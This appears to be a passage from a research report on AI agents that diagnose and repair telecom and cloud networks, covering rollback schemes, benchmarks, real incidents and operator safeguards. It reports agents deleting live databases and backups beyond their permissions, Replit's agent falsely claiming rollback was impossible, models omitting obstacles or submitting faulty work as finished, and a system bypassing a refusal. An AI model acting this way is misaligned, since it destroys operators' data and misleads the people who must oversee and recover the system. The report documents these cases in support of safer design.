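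Few other operators seem to have followed. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 30 network engineers, in which two thirds had heard of verification but only 30% had tried it. Of ten other engineers interviewed, two had tried Batfish in production and neither was still using it. The samples are small, and the researchers recruited through network operators' forums, where interest in such tools may be higher than average.

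The usual obstacle is that the model doesn't support everything the network uses. Among surveyed engineers who knew the tools, 74% named missing protocols or features as a main barrier. Krentsel and colleagues, mostly from Google, gave Batfish 1,500 production router configurations, and it couldn't read any of them completely enough to continue.

A handwritten model that assumes every router follows the written standard would also miss the faults in real router software. In one case at Google, a router from one manufacturer sent an unusual but valid BGP message that crashed the routing software on another manufacturer's router and caused a partial outage. In another, two manufacturers' timers worked badly together after a major cable cut, and the network was severely congested for tens of minutes.

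### Simulated copies and AI-written models

Krentsel and colleagues propose running the manufacturers' own software in a simulated copy of the network. The copy takes a few minutes to tens of minutes to start, then accepts new configurations much faster. Engineers can log in to the simulated routers with their usual tools, so it is also a good place to practise manual repairs.

The simulated routers run on ordinary servers, so they don't reproduce the behaviour of the specialised chips that forward traffic. *Aether* (2026) states that the most faithful copies are also the hardest to run at large scale.

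A simulated copy also tests only one situation at a time. A network with 200 links has 200 possible single failures, 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 combinations of three. At one minute each, testing the single failures takes a little over three hours, the pairs about two weeks and the combinations of three about two and a half years. Running many copies at once is faster but costs more. Researchers still use mathematical models because a model can examine all the combinations together.

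AI may make those models cheaper to maintain. In *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026), one AI agent extended a verifier to cover new features while another invented test networks to expose its mistakes. To pass a test, the verifier had to accept the routes that a trusted reference produced and reject any others. Two AI models each added three features for $19 to $42 per feature, and every finished version passed all of its 544 to 648 tests. A smaller AI model failed on all three features.

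The agents at first followed the published standard for one feature, but the tests showed that the reference chose routes in a different order. Human programmers also struggle to find such differences. For two of the three features, however, the reference was Batfish, so the agents had matched another handwritten model. Only the third feature was tested against real router software.

In every run, the verifier passed all the existing tests and then failed some new ones that the testing agent invented, so further mistakes may remain. One finished version was also too slow to be useful. It spent more than 20 minutes on a question about 18 routers that another version answered in 0.16 seconds. The agent fixed this after the researchers told it that speed mattered.

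Protogeros and colleagues check only the state a network settles into after a change. They note that methods for predicting performance still scale poorly, and that operators also care about what happens while routes are changing. Both gaps matter for recovery, because a brief flood of messages can crash a router before the network settles. A verifier set to check for this could have predicted that deleting the Rogers filter would spread the internet's routes into OSPF, but not necessarily that the core routers would run out of capacity and crash.

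Verification also depends on people stating the right requirements. A change can satisfy every rule about customers' traffic and still cut engineers off from the routers. Operators should add a few rules about recovery, for example that the operations centre can still reach every router after the change, and that the out-of-band path doesn't pass through the equipment being changed. They should apply the same rules to the configuration they would roll back to. Engineers can then rehearse the rollback in a simulated copy of the network, although they still need physical routers to find out whether the hardware can survive the restart.

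## AI agents that repair networks, in experiments and incidents

Engineers can test a planned change on a simulated copy of the network, but an AI agent repairing a live failure often has to act on a guess, which can make the failure worse if it is wrong. Researchers have built agents that undo their own failed repairs, and have tested how often agents find and fix faults, almost always on simulated systems. Accidents at Amazon, Replit and PocketOS, none of them network outages, show what can happen to backups and rollback when an agent has too much freedom.

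### STRATUS, an agent that undoes failed repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs cloud services without human help. One agent detects failures, a second diagnoses them, a third tries repairs, and a fourth undoes repairs that fail. The first two have read-only access. The third can make changes, but only with commands that STRATUS can reverse. If it tries to delete a file, for example, the software moves the file to a backup volume instead.

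STRATUS measures the severity of a failure in state s as

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees, L the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights are positive numbers. A complete crash has infinite severity.

The repairing agent works in batches of up to 20 commands. STRATUS saves the state before each batch and keeps the changes only if

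μ(after) ≤ μ(before)

STRATUS keeps a batch of changes only if severity is no higher than before. Otherwise it restores the state saved before the batch, so no series of batches can leave the system worse than the agent found it.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that replaces a faulty program with a version that is also faulty. The severities below are from the paper, while the counts behind them are invented, with weights of 1, 2 and 3:

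| Moment | Alerts | Broken guarantees | Unhealthy machines | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 + 2 + 9 = 15 |
| The agent has stopped the program | 6 | 3 | 4 | 6 + 6 + 12 = 24 |
| The agent has started the new version | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 + 6 + 18 = 30 |
| STRATUS has undone the batch | 4 | 1 | 3 | 15 |

The guarantee doesn't cover the time in between, when customers experience a failure twice as severe as the original. STRATUS has to allow this because many good repairs briefly make things worse. In another example, moving work off a failing machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9.

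STRATUS solved more problems when it could undo a failed repair before trying again. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o model, it solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had only one attempt per problem. On a second set, ITBench, it solved 9 of 18, but that score is less impressive because in eight problems the simulated fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected programs, whereas a real misconfiguration would usually remain after a restart.

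The rule works only if its measure of severity captures the harm a repair causes. In September 2025, Optus customers could not reach the emergency number while ordinary calls still worked. If a repair had that side effect and no alert covered emergency calls, STRATUS would keep the repair.

The proof also assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent changes the system at a time. Both assumptions are harder to meet on a telecom network, where routers choose new routes automatically, and engineers and other controllers also make changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, particularly when an action affects something outside the system.

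### Actions that no rollback can reverse

Deleted data is the simplest example of damage that a rollback can't undo. Reloading a router's saved configuration won't bring back customer records or logs that an agent has erased. STRATUS blocks destructive commands or converts them into reversible ones, though Chen and colleagues warn that its rules may miss some.

An agent may also cut off its own access. If a repair blocks management traffic to a router, an undo agent elsewhere on the network can't send the router a command to reverse the change. Timed rollback avoids this problem because the router itself holds the earlier configuration and the timer.

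Messages to other networks are the hardest to take back. If an agent withdraws a BGP route by mistake, neighbouring networks pass the withdrawal on, and traffic from much of the world may stop within minutes. The agent can announce the route again, but it can't recover the calls that failed in the meantime. Some networks also temporarily ignore a route that changes repeatedly, so an agent that tries several repairs in a row could prolong the outage.

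Sometimes an agent can't tell whether there is anything to undo. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how agents recover from faults in the middle of a task, gives the example of a payment that goes through but whose reply gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout, and if it tries again, the customer may pay twice. An agent that loses contact with a router just after sending it a command has the same problem, so it should read the router's settings before repeating or reversing the command.

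An operator can sort commands in advance by whether and how they can be reversed. An agent could run a command on its own if the router will undo it automatically, but need a person's approval if nobody can undo it.

### Finding and fixing faults in simulated networks

STRATUS repairs cloud software. Tests on simulated networks began to appear at about the same time, and the early scores were low.

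In *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 planned data centre capacity, repaired broken routing and corrected faulty access rules. They got an average of 24% of the tasks right, and no agent reached 60%. One agent gave a router the wrong address and broke connections that had been working. NetArena checks for such harm after every step, which is a stricter standard than the one in STRATUS, which ignores temporary harm within a batch. The stricter standard suits emergency calls better, but if applied rigidly it would forbid useful repairs such as restarting a router.

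The NetArena results also show why a short trial can't establish that an agent is safe. On 150 access-rule problems, two agents had similar safety scores, but on 2,000 problems one was noticeably less safe. An agent that damages the network in 2% of its repairs has about a 5% chance of completing 150 repairs without doing any damage:

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tested only diagnosis. Its benchmark, NIKA, gives agents more than 30 tools for examining a simulated network. On 150 incidents, GPT-5 detected a problem 89% of the time, located the fault 69% of the time and identified the cause 55% of the time. It located 97% of failed links but had more trouble with overloaded equipment, often giving vague answers such as "transient congestion".

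Results from 2026 are higher but vary greatly with the task. In *NetConfArena*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) had agents configure small simulated networks using the command lines of real routers. The agents had up to 20 turns to try settings, check the results and make corrections. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, completed 85% of 480 tasks. The hidden tests did not cover every possible side effect, so some configurations that passed may have broken something else.

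Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*. They introduced several faults at once into networks of 20 to 754 devices and asked nine models for a corrected configuration. The best model completely repaired only 25% of the 231 networks. Models restored up to 60% of the lost functions on average, but they often broke something that had worked. Protogeros and colleagues conclude that a verification program should check each proposed repair and return failed repairs to the model for another attempt.

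Agents are now much better at diagnosing a fault that somebody has described accurately. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gave three agents trouble tickets like those customers and help desks write. When the fault was real, the agents scored between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1, and they did about as well when the ticket blamed the wrong device. But when the network was healthy and the ticket was mistaken, the agents reported a fault in 11% to 24% of the runs they finished. In those runs, they usually disproved the reported symptom, then kept looking until they found something harmless to blame.

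Vague tickets led to more false diagnoses. When a complaint contained no device names or addresses, Anthropic's Claude Code reported a nonexistent fault in 74% of the runs it finished. False diagnoses matter more once an agent can act on them. If 20 of 100 tickets described real faults, and an agent found all 20 but also reported faults for 16% of the other 80, about 13 of its 33 repairs would be to healthy equipment.

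### Repairs to running cloud systems

Of the 2026 tests, *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a live repair. It tested whether agents could diagnose and repair 90 failures introduced into running cloud software. STRATUS, now using Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 78.5%. Claude Code repaired 76% with the same model, and OpenAI's Codex repaired 64% with GPT-5.4. When the researchers added minor, unrelated disturbances, STRATUS's score fell to 61%, while the other two agents' scores barely changed.

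The agents did much worse on 13 failures of kinds that earlier tests had left out. Even without the disturbances, the agents both diagnosed and repaired only 15% to 28% of these. Some were overloads that continue after their original cause is gone, like the one that kept AWS from launching servers in October 2025. No agent identified both interacting problems that caused such an overload. In another case, a disk was returning errors, and none of the agents checked it.

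The models in these tests are some months old, and newer ones would probably score higher. Newer agents may still handle rare faults worse than common ones, because they have far fewer examples of rare faults to learn from.

### Deleted systems at Amazon, Replit and PocketOS

Four people told the Financial Times that an AWS system was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after engineers let Amazon's Kiro coding agent make changes. According to The Decoder's summary of their account, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees quoted in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers involved had not needed a second person's approval.

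Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but does not give its length. It now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. The Financial Times reported a second incident involving an AI tool. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that this one happened elsewhere in Amazon.

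Both explanations may be right, since the agent could have chosen a deletion that the wrong permissions allowed. Deleting and recreating a system removes its working parts along with the broken ones, whereas a rollback returns it to an earlier state. Neither side has said whether AWS had an earlier state to restore or why the recovery took so long.

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent for building software deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a freeze on changes. The agent then told him that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work". According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback feature covers database changes.

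Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reports that the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback systems and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent. For network recovery, the most worrying part of the incident is the agent's false statement. A tired engineer who believed it might start a long rebuild even though a working copy was available. People should check for backups with a tool that doesn't rely on what the agent says.

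In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, writes that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its volume-level backups with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. According to the AI Incident Database, this happened on 24 April 2026, when the agent was working on a test system but used an access token with much wider permissions. The deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

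Railway eventually recovered the data, apparently all of it. Tom's Hardware reports that the company also added safeguards and extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Such a delay lets people reverse a deletion that happened too fast to stop. The lesson for networks, as after the AWS outage of October 2025, is that an agent's credentials should not give it access to the store of old configurations.

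### When the model is on the other side of the outage

Many AI agents use a large model that another company hosts. The agent's software may run next to the operator's routers, but at each step it sends its latest readings over the internet and waits for the model's response. In NIKA, GPT-5 took an average of seven steps and 28 tool calls per incident. Such an agent depends on the network it is supposed to repair, and can't take its next step if the operator's internet connection fails.

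The agent can also cut its own connection to the model. Suppose a repair needs six changes and the third breaks the internet connection. The model can't send the remaining three or reverse the first three, so the network stays half changed. STRATUS suggests a way to recover, because its undo agent works backwards through a saved list and needs no model to make decisions. An operator could run that program locally and start it whenever the model has sent nothing for a minute. Chen and colleagues are exploring a version in which a model would choose what to undo, which would make recovery depend on reaching a model again.

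A separate internet connection helps if the operator's own network fails, but not if the model's host fails. The AWS outage of October 2025 took ChatGPT offline, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. An operator that runs its systems in the same cloud region as its agent's model could lose both at once. No published outage appears to have cut a repair agent off from its model this way, so the risk is inferred from how agents work.

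### A local model, a second model or a person

An operator could keep a smaller model on its own computers. That removes the need for the internet, but the small models tested so far are far less capable:

| Task | Larger model | Smaller model that can run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the cause of a fault (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5: 55% | GPT-OSS 20B: 5.5% |
| Configuring a network (Liu and colleagues) | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 74–85% | Qwen3 32B: 23–42%; Qwen3 8B: 5–9% |

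GPT-OSS ran on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A telecom company can afford much more hardware and could run a larger open model, but it would still have to keep the computers powered and connected to the out-of-band network during an outage. Unless a local model does well in the operator's own tests, it should only read logs and suggest explanations.

A second large model from another company protects against the failure of one host. It can also check the first model's diagnosis, with a person deciding when they disagree. This works best if the two make different mistakes. In FaulT-Bench, Claude Code wrongly reported faults on 11% of healthy networks, and an agent using GPT-5 did so on 16%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong at once only about 2% of the time:

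0.11 × 0.16 ≈ 0.02

For the vaguest tickets, the same calculation gives 33%, because the individual rates rise to 74% and 45%. Two models therefore give much less protection when the information is poor. Their errors are probably also related, since Clark and colleagues found that every agent they tested tended to pursue the first plausible fault it saw. Both models may also need the same internet connection.

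A person doesn't need a hosted model but may take hours to arrive, as staff did at Rogers. The human fallback is still essential because, of the three, only a person can approve an irreversible action or drive to a site and restart a router.

These fallbacks work best together. Local undo software can reverse an unfinished repair within minutes, and a local model can help staff read the logs while engineers gain access. The second hosted model is most useful before an outage, when both models are reachable and can check each other's proposed changes.

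### What an agent has to hand over

An engineer who takes over from an agent needs to know what it changed before she changes anything. A useful entry in the record might be: "03:12:40, Lyon router 2, port 7 switched off, previously on, change confirmed, still in force." If the agent never received confirmation, the entry should mark the change as unconfirmed, because the port may still be on.

The record should also list the explanations the agent tested, the measurements for and against each one, and anything it could not reach or read. Without that last item, "no faults found on the core routers" could mislead a reader if the agent was able to log in to only three of the eight.

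Software outside the model should write the list of the agent's actions. NIKA, for example, records every tool call with its time, inputs and reply, and the state of the network at that moment. STRATUS keeps the earlier state of everything it changes. An operator can copy both kinds of record to a computer that engineers can reach through the out-of-band network.

An agent's own summary is less reliable, as Lemkin found at Replit. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its new GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work in two of its tests. The same omission in a handover could send an engineer looking in the wrong place, though the tests did not cover network repair. In NetConfArena, DeepSeek's models submitted faulty work as finished in 3% to 15% of runs. In one setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro also gave up on 8% of tasks without changing anything, sometimes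 after an error message it could have dealt with.

An agent may repair a failure successfully but explain it wrongly. In SREGym without added disturbances, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 78.5% of failures, but both repaired and correctly diagnosed 54.8%. The diagnosis it submitted beforehand was therefore wrong in about 30% of its successful repairs. In some of these cases the agent corrected itself during the repair, and in others it applied a familiar remedy that happened to work. The record should mark such a fault as "service restored, cause unconfirmed", so that an engineer investigates before the fault recurs.

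The operator also has to decide when the handover begins. STRATUS may retry a repair nine times, and its rule depends on nobody else making changes meanwhile. An engineer must be able to stop it at any point. For a serious outage, the operator should call the engineer when the agent starts work. If she needs 45 minutes to connect and the agent gives up after 30, calling her at the start means she is ready 15 minutes after it gives up instead of 45.

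### Will agents restore networks faster than people?

There is a good case that AI agents will repair networks faster than engineers. An agent can start within seconds at any hour and compare thousands of log entries without tiring. In SREGym, which simulates failures, the three strongest agents averaged 6 to 13 minutes per repair attempt. Engineers needed about 14 hours to find the cause at Rogers and about six hours to find a working repair at Optus in 2023, though the simulated failures were much smaller.

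Companies that use such agents also report much faster diagnosis. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, describes one agent that cut diagnosis time by 77% over six months and another that cut the time to find root causes by 26% across more than 3,000 incidents. Wang and colleagues cite an agent at Alibaba that located the faulty device with 95.5% accuracy in 357 incidents. However, every production report the review found came from the operator that built the agent. These figures also measure only diagnosis, which is one part of a recovery.

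For routine faults the evidence is already fairly convincing. The harder question is whether the time saved is worth the risk of a rare, very large mistake. Suppose a routine fault affects 1,000 customers, and an agent repairs it in 13 minutes instead of an hour. Each repair saves 47 minutes for each customer, or about 783 customer-hours. An outage like the one at Rogers, with 12 million customers offline for up to 26 hours, costs as much as 312 million. The agent's savings would disappear if it caused one such outage in every 400,000 repairs:

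312,000,000 ÷ 783 ≈ 400,000

No test is nearly large enough to show that an agent is that safe. An operator therefore has to limit how much of the network one repair can affect, so that the worst mistake cuts off a town rather than a country.

The same figures strongly support using agents to diagnose large outages. Shortening a Rogers-sized outage by one hour would save up to 12 million customer-hours, about the same as 15,000 routine repairs. Agents that only read data, much as Microsoft plans, could help shorten such an outage if they had the same out-of-band access as the engineers.

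## What operators and regulators ask of highly autonomous networks

The damage an agent's worst mistake can do depends on how much authority its operator has given it. In 2026 operators were still granting that authority one job at a time. Their alliance had listed the safeguards it wanted in place before they granted more. Governments had begun to write rules on resilience and on human control of AI, mostly in separate texts.

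### How far adoption has gone

In a TM Forum survey published in March 2026, 21% of respondents said their companies ran at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that the survey reached 125 people at 80 companies. A sample that small has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the rise could easily be chance. Telecoms Tech News reports that 81% of operators aim for Level 4 or above by 2030.

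Other surveys are less encouraging. Accenture found 79% of operators still at Level 0 or 1, and only 22% expecting to reach Level 4 by 2030. TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence* reports that more than two thirds of operators are at Level 2 or below, which is compatible with TM Forum's result. Part of the gap in the 2030 figures may exist because more operators aim for a level than expect to reach it. But Accenture's and TM Forum's figures for operators' current levels also differ, and TM Forum has found its own assessment tool too subjective.

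TM Forum began validating operators' claims in June 2025 and had issued 48 certificates by that November, according to TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025). It reported 40 validations for 17 operators in June 2026 and awarded more than 35 that November, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). If these batches don't overlap, the total is above 120. This total is not a count of Level 4 networks, because TM Forum also validates Levels 2 and 3.

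According to TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025), validating one job in one part of a network takes two steps. A TM Forum-certified evaluator scores the work with TM Forum's assessment tool, and the operator then submits the result for an independent audit. The scope can be very narrow. The Malaysian operator DNB and its supplier Ericsson earned a full Level 4 score for managing throughput, a single service within service assurance, according to TelecomDrive's *DNB, Ericsson secure TM Forum’s validation of Level 4 Autonomy*.

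Validating autonomy for one narrow use at a time leaves many boundaries between automated and manual work. Telefónica had 12 Level 4 use cases in operation at the end of 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Telefónica Targets Level 4 Network Autonomy by 2030*. During an outage, an engineer there would need to know which jobs the software was doing and where each job ended.

### Deutsche Telekom's list of permitted actions

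Deutsche Telekom has used an AI agent on its German mobile network since November 2025. The RAN Guardian Agent searches public sources for upcoming events, checks whether nearby antennas can carry the expected traffic, and reallocates capacity or changes settings if they can't. Geelen (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* that the agent started more than 100 corrective actions by itself at Christmas markets in its first month. During the February carnival season, it checked the 611 mobile sites serving about 130 events and adjusted the five that reached peak load.

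Deutsche Telekom's AI agents make most decisions themselves, but the company can limit the risk by giving them a finite list of safe actions, according to Ahmed Hafez, who leads its work on AI in networks. A human team reviews what the agents do, and "we can stop the AI at any point", Hafez told a conference in 2025 (TelecomTV, *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*, 2025). The company is keeping human approval for critical changes as it extends agents from the radio network to the rest of its network, Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*.

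Limiting an agent to a short list of actions makes rollback easier, because engineers can write and test the reverse of each action in advance. But actions that are safe one at a time may be dangerous together. Reducing the power of one antenna does little harm if its neighbours cover the area, but doing so to all of them leaves a gap in coverage. The list therefore also needs a limit on how many sites an agent may change at once.

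Human approval depends on someone recognising which changes are critical. Rogers had a procedure for high-risk changes in 2022, but its algorithm had rated the change that caused that year's outage "Low". Approval also gives engineers limited practice, because they can accept an agent's proposal without having to find the fault themselves.

The stop control helps in an outage only if staff can still reach it. Geelen explains that the RAN Guardian uses Google's Gemini model and several Google cloud services. If the connection to Google failed, the agent would probably stop by itself and leave the antennas with their latest settings. That is tolerable for a carnival, but it would be worse for an agent halfway through a change to the core network, where Deutsche Telekom plans to extend its use of agents with a system called MINDR.

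### NGMN's safeguards

The report that the mobile operators' alliance NGMN published in August 2026 contains the fullest list of what operators want from agents. It is not a standard and binds nobody, but it shows what large operators think is missing. Its main safeguards protect the three parts of recovery very unevenly:

| Safeguard | Access | Skill | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance simulation | Protected if the simulation includes the management network | Staff can practise on the same copy | Staff can test the return path |
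| Reversible actions | Protected only if the router reverses the change itself | No help | Direct help |
| Kill switch | Staff need access to use it | No help | Stops new damage but repairs nothing |
| Fallback mode | Depends on where the fallback runs | Needed if people are the fallback | Helps if the older method still works |

NGMN wants an agent's proposed changes tested on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, before the agent makes them on the live network. New agents should also work in an isolated test system before joining others. Critical changes may also need a person's approval or an automated certification step.

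Simulation suits planned changes better than emergency repairs. Measurements from the network keep its digital twin, a simulated copy, up to date. If an outage stops those measurements, the twin may still show the network as it was before the failure, and a repair that works on the twin may fail on the real network. Operators should label the twin's data with its age and should not treat a successful test on stale data as permission to act.

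NGMN asks that actions which might affect service be authorised, traceable and "reversible where necessary". Under that wording, an operator could decide that a change which has always worked does not need to be reversible.

### Stopping an agent in an orderly way

A kill switch that only cuts an agent's power can leave a change half finished, as can a lost connection to the agent's model. NGMN therefore wants a controlled shutdown that protects the live network and saves all operational data, including logs. A person or software could trigger it, for example when service falls below a threshold or an agent starts behaving erratically.

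NGMN does not specify whether the agent should complete an unfinished change, reverse the steps already taken, or freeze. Reversing is usually best, because the network was at least in a known state before the agent started. But if the agent was moving traffic off a router that was about to fail, completing the change would be better. Operators have to decide beforehand for each kind of change, because nobody will have time during an outage.

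The agent should not run its own shutdown either, since staff may be stopping it because its judgement has failed. Separate software should shut it down, much as STRATUS uses a separate program to undo failed repairs. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) cites an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its first request was refused. An agent like that might also try to get around an instruction to stop, so the routers have to reject its commands.

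Automatic triggers recreate the problem Optus had in 2023, when 90 routers with the same limit disconnected together. If every agent stops when traffic falls by 20%, a national fault will stop all of them at once. That may be right if an agent caused the fault, but if a cut cable caused it, the network loses its automatic repairs when it most needs them. Agents that only read data should keep running in both cases.

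NGMN also proposes giving an agent permission only for the task at hand, and having that permission expire on a timer. NGMN presents this as a security measure, but it may do more for recovery than the kill switch. Suppose a router accepts an agent's commands only with a permission that lasts 15 minutes, and the agent last received one at 02:00. If engineers lose contact with both the agent and the router at 02:05, the router still stops accepting the agent's commands at 02:15. This works only if the router checks the expiry time itself and the service that renews permissions stops when people tell it to or when it loses contact with them.

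### What takes over when the agent stops

NGMN calls for fallback modes without defining them. The quickest fallback would be to return to the older scripts and closed loops that agents use as tools. These programs behave predictably, but somebody has to keep their thresholds up to date. After an agent has decided when to run each script for two years, the old thresholds might no longer suit the network. Running one region on the older automation for a day every few months would show whether they still do.

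An agent could also keep working but ask for approval of each change. NGMN suggests introducing Level 4 systems in this supervised mode, and an operator could return to it after a problem. The number of changes makes this difficult. If an agent makes 600 changes an hour and an engineer needs one minute to assess each, reviewing them all would occupy ten engineers full time. The operator would have to slow the agent down or postpone everything except urgent repairs.

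The last fallback is for people to run the network by hand, and only this fallback fully tests their skill. NGMN lists "skills transformation" among the industry's tasks, but the term refers to preparing staff to work with agents. NGMN does not propose a minimum amount of manual practice.

NGMN finds that existing frameworks do not sufficiently cover how an agent hands engineers a problem it can't solve, or how engineers check, override or adjust an agent's decisions while it runs. Standards tend to be written on the assumption that a highly autonomous network needs few people. Many of the dashboards that engineers would use to approve decisions or step in do not exist yet. NGMN warns that each operator may invent its own method, which would make safety inconsistent.

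The report names human override as a requirement but leaves operators to define together what they need from it. Those details matter most when several agents work together. If an engineer overrides the agent for the radio network, its supervising agent may classify the task as unfinished and assign it to another agent. An override therefore has to apply to the equipment and the goal, whichever agent is involved.

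### Can an agent earn autonomy?

NGMN proposes that each agent have a trust score that changes with its performance. An agent that consistently does well could gain more autonomy and responsibility. The score might draw on the accuracy of its decisions, the share of its changes that succeed and how often it reports faults that don't exist. A related reputation system would combine ratings from several parties, give older events less weight, and use thresholds to limit what the agent may access.

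There is a good argument for extending an agent's authority gradually as it builds a record of real work. That record is better evidence than a supplier's demonstration, and the alternative is to give the agent full authority on its first day or never. People gain responsibility in much the same way. For common faults that affect few customers, a few thousand repairs can show fairly precisely how often an agent fails.

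The Rogers algorithm also rewarded past success, and it relaxed the checks just before the change that disconnected the country. NGMN's design is better because an agent can lose trust as well as gain it, fixed policies still limit what a trusted agent may do, and other software monitors its behaviour during a change. The suggested metrics still share the central weakness of the Rogers rating, because they track how often an agent succeeds but not how bad its failures are.

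Suppose two agents each make 10,000 changes. The first fails ten times, and each failure disconnects 1,000 customers for an hour, for a total of 10,000 customer-hours of lost service. The second fails once and disconnects ten million customers for ten hours, or 100 million customer-hours. The second agent has the higher success rate, 99.99% against 99.9%, but it causes 10,000 times as many customer-hours of lost service.

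Most of the time the severe failure won't have happened yet, so the record will contain nothing about it. If an agent has made n changes without a severe failure, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with its record (at 95% confidence) is about

3 / n

An agent that has made 1,000 changes without a failure could still have a true failure rate of one in 333. The break-even rate for routine repairs is one Rogers-sized outage in 400,000 repairs. To show from its record alone that it stays below that rate, an agent would have to make 1.2 million repairs without such an outage. The RAN Guardian took about 100 actions in its first month, and at that pace 1.2 million repairs would take about 1,000 years.

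Giving old events less weight makes this worse. If an event loses half its weight every three months, a national outage has a sixteenth of its weight left after a year. That is sensible for routine errors that the supplier has since corrected, but a severe failure should stay on the record until somebody has shown that the same thing can't happen again.

NGMN wants each agent to keep one identity for life so that its history stays attached to it. It also warns that an agent that learns from its work may later fail a test it once passed. If an operator replaces the AI model inside an agent, the agent keeps its identity and reputation but may behave quite differently, so part of its record should lapse until it has repeated the tests.

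### Making a record say something about rare disasters

Near misses are more informative than successes. A severe failure usually needs an agent to propose a dangerous change and a safeguard to miss it, and an operator can measure the two separately. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous change once in 2,000 times, and the safeguard misses one dangerous change in 500. If the two are unrelated, a dangerous change gets through once in

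2,000 × 500 = 1,000,000

changes. Nobody could measure that rate directly in a reasonable time. But 20,000 ordinary changes would produce about ten dangerous proposals to count, and 5,000 deliberately faulty proposals in a test system would reveal about ten misses. The operator learns from 25,000 trials what would otherwise take millions.

The weak point is the assumption that an agent's mistakes and a safeguard's failures to catch them are unrelated. Plausible mistakes are the kind an agent is most likely to make and a safeguard is most likely to miss. At Facebook in 2021, the audit tool failed on the command it needed to stop. The faulty proposals in the test should therefore include real mistakes by agents and engineers, and a team that did not build the safeguard should choose them.

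The record also has to separate different kinds of work, which the Rogers rating did not. Agents should also be tested on rare faults in simulation, since the agents that Clark and colleagues tested did far worse on unfamiliar failures. An agent that correctly hands a hard problem to a person should not lose points for it, or the score will reward guessing.

A good record can justify letting an agent act on a few sites without waiting for approval, but even a good record should not raise the number of sites the agent can change at once.

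As an agent's trust score rises, it gets more of the routine work, and the engineers who would have to take over get less practice. Before giving the agent a new task, an operator could also require staff to show that they can stop the agent, do the task by hand and restore the earlier configuration. NGMN does not propose this requirement, but it would fit easily into the gradual introduction that NGMN recommends.

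### What the rules require

Governments have addressed the subject through rules on network resilience, which cover outages from any cause, and rules on AI, which cover human control.

| Rule | Force | Tested recovery path | Human ability to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU cybersecurity regulation for cloud and DNS companies, 2024 | Binding | Regular tests of restoring backups | Not its subject |
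| UK telecom security regulations, 2022 | Binding | Copies of essential information, renewed regularly | Not its subject |
| Ofcom's resilience guidance, 2024 | Guidance on a binding duty | Resilient design, failover, processes and training | Through management access |
| Canadian outage reporting, 2023 | Binding | No | No |
| Australian emergency call rules, 2025 | Binding | For emergency calls only | No |
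| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology, 2025 | Voluntary | Advises failsafes and manual skills | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding from December 2027 | No | Yes |

The EU sets the clearest requirement for a tested recovery path. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, requires cloud companies, data centres, DNS providers and some other digital businesses to test regularly whether they can restore their systems from backup copies. The regulation covers rollback well, but it does not apply to a telecom operator's network as such.

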